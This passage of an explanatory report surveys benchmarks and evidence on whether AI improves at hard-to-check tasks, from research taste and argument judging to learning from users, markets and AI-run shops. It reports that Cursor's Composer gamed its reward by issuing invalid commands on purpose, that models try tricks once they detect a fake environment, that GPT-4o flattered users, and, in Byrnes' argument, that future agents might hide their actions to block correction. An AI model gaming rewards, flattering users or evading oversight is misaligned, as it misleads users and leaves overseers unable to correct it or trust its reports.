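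The 64 per cent figure comes from moments when the person had chosen badly, so it does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the models' proposals won only about 20 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the grader doesn't simply prefer AI answers. But AI graders can share blind spots with the models they score, and Anthropic itself reports that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

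### Whether training in mathematics helps elsewhere

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that do well in mathematics. The tests included other reasoning tasks, such as science questions, coding, planning and logic, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The paper's Transferability Index compares a model's gain on other tasks with its gain in mathematics. Gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks in only some of the models.

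Comparing released models can't explain the difference, because their developers used different data and methods. The study therefore also trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in a controlled experiment. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other areas too, while training it to imitate worked solutions often reduced its general ability. This fits the idea that small, targeted updates leave the rest of a model's knowledge unchanged.

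Most of the other tasks in the study also have answers that a program can check. The experiment therefore shows transfer from one checkable subject to others, but it does not show whether training in mathematics would help a model choose a product or a research question. The rest of the evidence is less direct and consists of models' scores on harder-to-check work. Developers rarely disclose everything they trained these models on, so a rising score might reflect either transfer or training on similar tasks.

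### Judging philosophical arguments

In philosophy, experts often disagree about a conclusion but can still agree that a particular argument is bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, use this to build a benchmark called LMCA. It contains 560 short texts that defend a position in decision theory, philosophy or AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument overall and for qualities such as correctness and strength, and models rate the same arguments.

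According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores constant differences, so rating every argument two points too high doesn't lower a model's score. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible judge would score about 85, because the experts don't fully agree with one another.

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score mostly means agreement with one person. As a check, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with models.

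LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other two parts are easier to check. One is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, on which Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent right. The other tests consistency, for example whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. A program can catch that mistake without knowing whether A is true.

The index has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and the estimated ceiling is about 91. If scores were going to level off far below that ceiling, the rise should have begun to slow by then, though the easier parts of the index raise the scores somewhat. On LMCA alone, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect scores to approach the ceiling from about August 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd extends a longer trend and projects that models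 will match experts in the first half of 2028. His *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) also reports similar progress on RedwoodBench, where people grade models' comments on AI alignment research notes.

Recognising a bad argument is easier than writing a good one, and the index does not yet include a score for writing arguments. But a model that judges arguments better could help train one that writes them better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents evidence that simple fine-tuning brings out models' ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning, and proposes using the method to develop reward models. Developers would then face the usual risk that the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. If they trained on ratings like these, LMCA would also no longer be evidence of transfer from other subjects.

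### Designing experiments and judging proposals

Two benchmarks with similar names gave very different results on models' research taste. In August 2026, models did little better than chance on TASTE, where they choose between research proposals. In October, the best model beat human experts on TasteVal, where models design a series of experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets their results. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code, so differences in programming skill should matter little. Each run ends after 40 hours of use on one graphics processor or 120 hours in total. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each problem, and kept the best attempt.

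Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours

Both figures are the hours needed to reach the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert reached that score in 40 hours and the model in 20, the multiplier is 2. The multiplier was 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023, and 2.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) for Claude Opus 5.5. It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that.

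The quality of the final results, however, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Late in a run, many more hours often bring only a small improvement, so a slightly better researcher can save a lot of time. Progress in the same runs can therefore look like sudden acceleration or steady growth, depending on the unit. This complicates any claim that different skills follow "the same curve", since one test counts hours saved and another counts correct answers.

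Opus 5.5's advantage did not come from radical ideas. An AI grader found no component new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, and the human experts produced none either. The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

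*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A Claude model wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers' scores favour the proposal these researchers preferred an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

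With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was barely above chance but clearly below the human estimate. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which is compatible with guessing. These results show no sign of improvement.

The human figure should also be treated with caution, because agreement among the researchers was only 53 per cent before they discussed their judgements. In a discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no such chance to talk over their judgements. The respondent agreed, but argued that adjusting a model's reasoning effort is a more principled way to vary how much it thinks. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answer the same question, models may pay too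 much attention to how directly each one answers it.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two benchmarks differ most in feedback. In TasteVal, a model tests its ideas by running experiments and can try something else when a score is low. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise. In TASTE, nobody carries out the proposals, so the model has to judge them from the text alone. Its judgments are compared with researchers' preferences, which may differ from what would work. *TastyBench*, another project on measuring taste, calls the skill tested by TasteVal tactical taste, which means choosing how to pursue a research goal. TASTE is closer to a test of choosing the goal itself.

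Two further experiments by Jaffe and Sherburn support this explanation. In one, models had to predict an experiment's score from the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Errors have fallen slowly. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows, and on the current trend they would close 90 per cent of it in October 2030. Models are therefore improving much faster at searching with feedback than at predicting what will work.

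In the other experiment, the researchers hid the scoring function and the validation data on four of the problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, either fall could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the results bear directly on Ord's prediction, because hiding the score made both models worse without slowing progress from one to the next. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the models could see the score and about 9.5 times as efficient when they could not. At one doubling every three months, halving the multiplier sets a model back by about three months.

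That is the pattern a lag would produce, but the feedback was missing only in a fairly mild way. The problems still had a precise score, and in almost every run the models built their own test sets to approximate it. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. The founder, by contrast, can't build a test set of customers who have already seen her product.

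### What researchers went on to do

Researchers can also compare a proposal with what people later chose to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. An AI judge looked for matches in the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rare matches counted for more.

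Human papers only partly match one another, so the agents' scores are relative to that level of overlap. The agents reached about 26 per cent of the human level in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas. They often found the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

Newer models did no better. In the area of machine learning systems, when agents could read one another's proposals, Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) scored 6.0 for ideas and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) scored 2.3, compared with a human level of 13.6. Several of the models were small, cheap ones like Flash-Lite, so these scores may not reflect what the strongest models could do.

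Matching also penalises originality, since a proposal better than anything people thought of would match nothing. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by asking experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so most of them were probably not good ideas that people had missed. However, the experts were judging likely success, and nobody had carried out the proposals.

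*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gives another reason to look at many ideas at once. When models and people started from the same earlier papers, the models' ideas covered a much narrower range, although human judges have sometimes rated individual AI ideas about as highly as experts' ideas. A laboratory that relied on one model could therefore receive a thousand sensible proposals and still miss whole areas of research. Running many copies would not help much if they all tended toward similar ideas.

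### Legal work, freelance projects and fiction

Scores are rising quickly on some professional work that used to need experts to judge its quality. The legal AI company Harvey has a benchmark of realistic legal tasks. According to Todd, GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent in November. The March figure is from the first version of the benchmark, so the test may have changed before November. Even if it did not, 16 per cent is too low to show whether scores will level off at a low level or a high one.

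The Remote Labor Index is more informative because its scores have risen further. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Any ceiling must therefore be above about 40 per cent, and progress shows no sign of slowing in the latest results.

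Freelance work requires judgement, but the grader can compare the agent's finished product with a professional's version. The agent does not have to find the client, decide what the client should have asked for or wait to see whether the product sells.

The usual measure of creative writing is readers' votes, as on Text Arena, where people compare two models' texts side by side. Todd reports steady improvement among the best models, apart from a brief decline with Claude Opus 4.8. These votes rank models against one another, so rising scores don't show how close the models are to good human writers. In a 2026 *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time, but a short passage doesn't test whether a writer can hold a reader's attention for a whole novel.

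Book sales are a rough test of AI's longer writing. Todd reports that about 20 per cent of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books earned about 10 per cent of revenue. If so, they earned less than half as much on average as other books. People do buy them, but sales depend on price, advertising and the author's name as well as quality.

The table puts the results together, grouped by what determines the score.

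| Test | What determines the score | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal: computing needed | Measured results of experiments | Doubling every 3.0 months since December 2025 |
| TasteVal: final result | Measured results of experiments | Doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 |
| Harvey's legal tasks | Completed tasks | 0 to about 16%, March to November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Comparison with a professional's work | 2.5% to 41.3%, October 2025 to November 2026 |
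| LMCA | Agreement with expert ratings | Steady rise over about three years |
| RedwoodBench | Human grades | Rising, according to Todd |
| TASTE | Researchers' preferences | 60% at best in August 2026; newer models near or below 50% in November |
| IdeaTaste | Similarity to later human papers | No improvement in newer models |
| Text Arena, creative writing | Readers' votes | Steady rise among the best models |
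| Anthropic's open-ended coding | A Claude model | Up 50 points to 76% in six months |
| Anthropic's next-step test | A Claude model that knows the outcome | 51% to 64%, November 2025 to April 2026 |

How hard a task is to check does not fully predict how quickly models improve at it. LMCA scores have risen steadily even though the test has no measured outcomes. The two tests without clear progress, TASTE and IdeaTaste, both concern which research to pursue before anyone has seen results. LMCA's arguments are self-contained, so a careful reader can find most of their flaws, but a research proposal with no visible flaw may still fail because of a fact that nobody knows yet.

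### Activities without a benchmark

Every test in the table needs a score, so the activities that are hardest to check are missing. The benchmarks themselves also favor what is easier to check. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear preferences, which left out the cases that most divided experts. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast, precise scores. Cooper and colleagues score individual arguments because they can't verify the conclusions. These are sensible ways to build a test, but each replaces a hard-to-check activity with its most checkable part.

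Anthropic's claim covers only the capabilities it can measure, so progress on others could be much slower. No test in the table covers choosing and launching a product, or choosing a line of research and following it for ten years. A test of that ten-year research task that began today would not have a final score until 2036.

The usual reply is that people made the same objection about tasks that AI now does well. Anthropic mentions explaining jokes, understanding what other people believe and solving riddles, and suggests that AI may also learn research taste after failing at it for a time. Todd adds financial analysis. The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said in January 2026 that AI's output was mostly "garbage". Four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months.

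This record is a good reason to distrust claims that a task is too subtle for AI just because it seems to require intuition. But the tasks it covers, though hard to describe in rules, weren't especially hard to check. Anyone who hears an explanation of a joke can tell within seconds whether it is right, and a senior analyst can find mistakes in a financial model in an afternoon. The founder's choice of product is especially hard to check.

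### A lag where there is a score

On hard-to-check tasks that have a workable score, the evidence suggests that models lag behind their progress on checkable tasks rather than level off at a lower standard. Models are still getting better at judging arguments, although their index score is already about four fifths of the estimated maximum. Scores on freelance projects have passed 40 per cent. In TasteVal, hiding the score lowered models' results but did not visibly slow their progress. The length of the lag is much less certain. Three months is plausible for short experiments with a hidden score, but there is no reason to assume the same for law or fiction.

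Models have barely begun to improve at choosing research directions, and their flat scores near chance could reflect a long lag, a permanently low ceiling or a test too small to detect modest gains. A version of TASTE with a thousand pairs would reduce the margin of error from about 10 points to about 3. If new models still scored near 50 per cent on it after two more years of rapid progress in mathematics and code, while researchers continued to agree with one another, Ord's prediction would look much stronger.

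## Learning from real users, customers and markets

People constantly react to an AI system in daily use by clicking on its advertisements, deleting its code, thanking it or no longer using it. These reactions are results that developers can train on, which they don't get from a research proposal that nobody carries out. Developers who train on them don't have to imitate them with simulated customers or AI graders.

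### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, distinguish judging an action in advance from rewarding it for its measured results, which they call grounded reward. An expert who rates a cake recipe is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. They think advance judgement limits what a system can learn, because the system cannot discover strategies that its raters underrate. Their examples of grounded signals include sales, exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels.

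Users would decide which measurements count. A neural network would combine them into one number, according to the user's goal. In the simplest version, someone who wants to get fitter might have the reward

r = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps walked)

The user's occasional reports of satisfaction would adjust the weights w. Between reports, the agent would learn from the measurements alone, so it could learn a lot from limited human feedback.

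AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples of learning from experience, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. That check is automatic, unlike measuring someone's health or a company's success. Silver and Sutton accept that learning in the real world takes time, and suggest that this may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

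Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the plan doesn't solve the hard problem of finding a reward that is safe to pursue. Letting user feedback set the weights on, say, a hundred measurements doesn't help if a very capable agent would do something terrible in pursuit of any combination of them. The fitness agent, for example, might get the highest reward by forcing its user to exercise.

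Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward before the harm becomes serious, though they offer no guarantee. Byrnes agrees that this works today, but argues that it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. Rewarding only the next hour's fitness would be safer, but would give up the long-term planning that makes the approach attractive. His argument is about future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Developers of today's much weaker systems have been able to correct them.

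### Clicks and changed opinions

Advertisers on Facebook often try several texts with the same picture and target audience. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) turned records of these trials into about 7 million pairs of texts. They trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate, then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

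For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate good advertisements. The click rate was about 3.3 per cent with this model and 3.1 per cent with the other, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain of roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

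The reward model picked the better text in only 57 per cent of new pairs. Its training data were also noisy. Each text had at least 2,000 views, and at that minimum, chance typically moves a click rate of 3 per cent by about 0.4 percentage points, twice the difference between the two language models. Training can tolerate a lot of random error, but the reward model also had errors that training could exploit. After too many training steps, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, so Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model and some human ratings to help choose which version to release.

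Advertisers mostly want purchases, but purchases were too rare to train on. By the usual formula for comparing two success rates, distinguishing a click rate of 3.1 per cent from one of 3.3 per cent takes about 120,000 views of each version. If one click in fifty led to a purchase, detecting the same relative difference in purchases would take about 6.3 million views of each. The founder could use such a tool to word her advertisement for spare parts, but not to decide whether to sell them.

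Political persuasion can also be measured quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a language model, usually for about nine minutes. A reward model learned from 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, the language model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and the reward model chose one.

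This made open-weight models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average, while commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, went from about 6 points to 9, roughly as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points in the open-weight models. The false claims probably didn't cause the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The reward model favoured replies with more factual claims, and accuracy wasn't part of the reward.

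A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so a score taken at the end of the conversation overstates the lasting change by a factor of more than two. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have such long political conversations outside a paid survey, and the experiments did not measure votes.

### Coding tools that learn from programmers

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described in 2025 how it learns from more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

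0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. After training, it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

The training method needs reactions to the current model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. For Tab, releasing an update and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

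By March 2026, Cursor was doing the same with Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they could release a new version every five hours, after testing it for serious faults. In a randomised comparison, the trained version's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, but they came from real programmers' ordinary work.

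They use real people because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating its user. Models also sometimes detect that their environment is fake and try tricks there to get a better reward, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward when it was trained on real users. At first, Cursor discarded attempts in which the agent gave an invalid command, so Composer learned to give one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because they complain when the work doesn't get done. That is true of faults users notice within the hour or so usually allowed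 for feedback, but code that is hard to maintain may not cause problems for a year.

GitHub also uses programmers' reactions to choose between models. It trains dozens of candidates a month, gives the best ones to a small share of users, and records how often those users accept or hide suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that one new model had a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate and produced 20 per cent more characters that programmers accepted and kept. Kept characters are the better measure, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and then delete it.

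### The GPT-4o flattery episode

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

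OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released the update. The problem was clear within two days of the full release, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the older version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

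Users rate advice before they know what it will lead to. Suppose the founder asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and sell farm parts, and that an enthusiastic answer would please 75 per cent of people in her position while a frank one would please 60 per cent. Suppose also that eighteen months later, 30 per cent of those who got the enthusiastic answer are glad of the advice, compared with 50 per cent of those who got the frank one. Thumbs-up ratings would then wrongly place the enthusiastic answer first, and collecting more ratings would make that wrong ranking more certain.

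*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, argues that using ratings or comparisons between user groups as feedback will inevitably produce flattery. That seems too strong as a general rule. A programmer who accepts a code suggestion can often see whether it matches what they were about to type, so Tab's reward has less of this problem. The risk of flattery is greatest when people want reassurance and cannot yet check the answer.

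The episode is also a problem for Silver and Sutton's proposal, which relies on user satisfaction to correct the other measurements. Here user satisfaction was the faulty measurement, and experts gave the earlier warning. But OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days, as Silver and Sutton would expect.

### Shops run by AI agents

A shop's profit is a slower but more complete measure than a click. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under the instructions quoted in *Project Vend*, the model had to make a profit from popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, take notes, talk to customers over Slack and set prices.

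In the first phase of running Anthropic's store, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their cost. The second phase, with newer models and better tools, made a profit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic says the agent had become reliable at finding products and setting profitable prices, but some employees could still take advantage of its eagerness to please.

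The improvement came from better general models, new instructions and new tools. Anthropic did not train a model specifically as a shopkeeper, so the result is evidence that skill carries over from other training, but it doesn't show that a model can learn from a shop's profits.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by an AI agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna's choice of stock was uneven. Early revenue totaled only $2,000, according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*. In the same piece, one of Andon's founders says that Luna can do each task separately but may lack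 something more strategic.

Even high sales would be hard to interpret, since people may visit because an AI runs the shop. Luna made the same point after 13 days in *On Running a Real Business*, writing that the shop needs quality to bring back people who first came for the novelty. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026, Andon's experiments had grown from a vending machine into several AI-run stores and cafes. That growth shows that the agents can operate businesses with human help, but not that the businesses can support themselves.

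Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs also makes simulated tests in which a model runs a vending machine. The real shops are harder to compare with one another than simulated runs, but they have exposed models to events a designer might leave out. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) recounts how journalists quickly manipulated the agent that ran a machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, and Luna's text mentions suppliers who stopped replying.

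A high simulated profit therefore shows that a model can manage stock and prices, but not that it can resist a determined customer. To measure the gap properly, Andon would have to run the same models in simulated shops and matching real ones. Even then, each real shop would provide one noisy result every few months.

### Learning on the job

An employee who had run Project Vend's shop for six months would know which colleagues try to cheat. A model keeps such knowledge only while it is in notes or in the model's context, the text it can refer to as it works. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data, and he compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. Between 30 and 50 per cent of an AI company's computing serves users, and a model encounters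 the habits of real organisations, and the mistakes it makes in them, only while doing that work.

AI companies answer that if training on millions of checkable tasks makes models very good at learning within a session, a long enough context could hold six months of work. Patel replies that context takes far too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Its permanent parameters, or weights, are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.075 bits per training token. Context therefore uses about 35 million times as much memory per token. Patel also thinks people learn by condensing experience into a few lessons, and he doubts that notes can replace this, since nobody could learn the saxophone from a previous student's notes.

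Many of these lessons apply to only one workplace. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was easy to train for, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a new training system for every such task would cost more than it saved.

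The method Patel discusses most is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose that after a week at the founder's company, a model has learned that one supplier answers the phone but never replies to email. With the week's work in its context, it gives "phone" a probability of 90 per cent as the next word in its plan. Without that context, it gives 20 per cent. The model with the context acts as teacher, and the same model without it acts as student. The student attempts a task, and training reduces the total difference between their predictions:

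loss = Σₜ D(student's probabilities for token t, teacher's probabilities for token t)

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The student gets guidance at every token instead of one score at the end, and nobody has to supply a reward. The student also doesn't have to memorise the whole week. But once the student makes a mistake, the teacher's guidance on the rest of the attempt is of little use, though the teacher can rewrite the attempt from that point.

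The student can learn only what the teacher has understood. If the teacher wrongly concludes from one lost order that farmers dislike fixed prices, this method will make the error permanent.

Patel's more speculative idea is dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation of what it has seen on the job and practises in it. An earlier system, EfficientZero, plays dozens of simulated Atari games for each step of the real one, so it would probably beat a novice at a new game if both had two hours to play. Dreaming about a company would be harder because a company is much more difficult to simulate than an Atari game.

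Microsoft describes a research method in which a model reflects on feedback, tries the task again and learns to reproduce its successful second attempts directly. The method suits only tasks that allow a second attempt.

### Little data, private data and long waits

Composer already updates its weights several times a day, but it learns from all its users' reactions together. Patel observes that successful products of this kind have had to learn the same thing across very many users, because one session provides too little data to train a model. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be a step towards what Patel wants.

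Privacy makes the shortage of data worse. If a model pooled lessons from every company that used it, it might reveal one company's prices or plans to a rival. Separate weights for each company would prevent this, but each copy could then learn from only one company's data. Patel also expects pooling to have diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a lot from their work and the next thousand adding less.

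Over longer periods it becomes hard to tell which decision deserves the credit. An agent that made 50 decisions a day for the founder would make about 27,000 in eighteen months, but the company's success or failure would be a single result for all of them. The agent can't replay a week at a real company to find out which decision mattered.

Silver and Sutton suggest returning to older methods for this problem, such as temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each situation s, and after every step adjusts it:

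V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the adjustment. If companies whose customers reorder in the second month usually survive, the agent can learn to treat an early reorder as a good sign without waiting to see whether the company survives. Computers learned to play backgammon very well this way. But they could finish as many games as they needed, and an agent has to see many companies survive or fail before it can learn which early signs predict survival.

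Learning by trial and error also means trying things that may be wrong. A bad Tab suggestion distracts a programmer for a moment, but a bad price can lose a customer, and a bad answer about someone's health can do lasting harm. Developers can limit the damage by testing on a few users first, but OpenAI did so with GPT-4o and still released the faulty update to a service that 500 million people used each week.

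Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and absorb what it learned if the rating was good. A week gives the user longer to notice mistakes than a single chat does. But the user may still rate the AI well for being agreeable, and many mistakes take longer than a week to appear.

### Fast and slow social rewards

Developers can already train on clicks, ratings and accepted suggestions, which arrive within minutes and in huge numbers. Changes in trust, reputation and a company's chances of survival emerge slowly, and a system can damage all three while its short-term rewards improve. Suppose exaggerated advertisements raise the founder's clicks by 6 per cent at once but drive away 1 per cent of her audience each month. At the end of a ten-week test like Meta's, she would still have nearly 4 per cent more clicks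 than with honest advertisements. The gain would be gone after six months, and after eighteen months she would have 12 per cent fewer clicks.

Some rewards arrive slowly but in large numbers. A chatbot company could check whether millions of users are still satisfied a year later, and so give long-term satisfaction the weight OpenAI promised. That would be enough data to detect small differences, but the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Jackson and colleagues take great care to avoid even slightly outdated data, because it makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far.

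A reward based on whether a company survives arrives slowly and rarely. A developer could open a thousand AI-run shops at once to get more results, but would have to pay rent on all of them and would still wait years to learn which had kept their customers' trust.

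## Forecasts of AI progress where outcomes are hard to check

If an AI system can learn to run a shop well only by running real shops, a data centre full of automated researchers could not quickly produce a good AI shopkeeper. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* applies this reasoning to most of the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Other forecasters think AI could outperform the best human experts at almost everything by the end of 2027. Hard-to-check outcomes explain part of this disagreement, but some of it would remain even if a program could check every outcome in a second.

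### Reed's argument and the premises it rests on

Reed argues that automating AI research would not rapidly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people in every field. His argument has five steps:

1. Most skills can be acquired only by practising them, and this is as true of machines as of people.
2. For the majority of tasks, AI companies have no suitable data for a model to practise on.
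3. Learning more from each example would not help, because in most cases the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulation cannot supply the data either. Automated researchers cannot tell whether a system is improving at a task they don't yet understand, and some data comes into being only when real buyers or voters react.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

Reed supports the first premise by pointing to AI systems' uneven abilities. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that developers would need such piecemeal work if training on one task reliably improved the others. This is reasonable evidence about current training methods, but weaker evidence about methods not yet invented.

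For the second premise, Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would then take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other tasks are in that position now. Published code is the work itself, whereas a biography of a president only describes the president's work. Models trained on plenty of advice about the card game Dominion can write convincing advice, but Reed finds that Claude isn't great at playing it.

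The third premise is too strong. No data exists on the sales of the founder's unlaunched product, and better learning methods cannot change that. But thousands of past launches have left some evidence about skill at choosing products, which is different from the result of one choice. The records of those launches are biased and incomplete, so a learner that could get more out of them would have an advantage.

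The fourth premise is stronger, because agents do exploit errors in simulators, and simulated customers are least reliable for new products. But a simulator only has to be good enough to improve the system's current performance, and simulated users based on real messages have done this for writing assistants.

The argument also depends on deployment being slow, a premise Reed doesn't list. He calls deployment laborious, painful and expensive, but if companies could collect the missing data in three months, his first five steps would all be true and superintelligence could still arrive soon after automated research. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, the fourth and this unlisted one.

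Reed concludes that organisations with records of real work should have more bargaining power than they realise, and that AI companies may take over whole industries one at a time to get the feedback. He also thinks policymakers pay too much attention to what AI companies do internally.

### Forethought's reply

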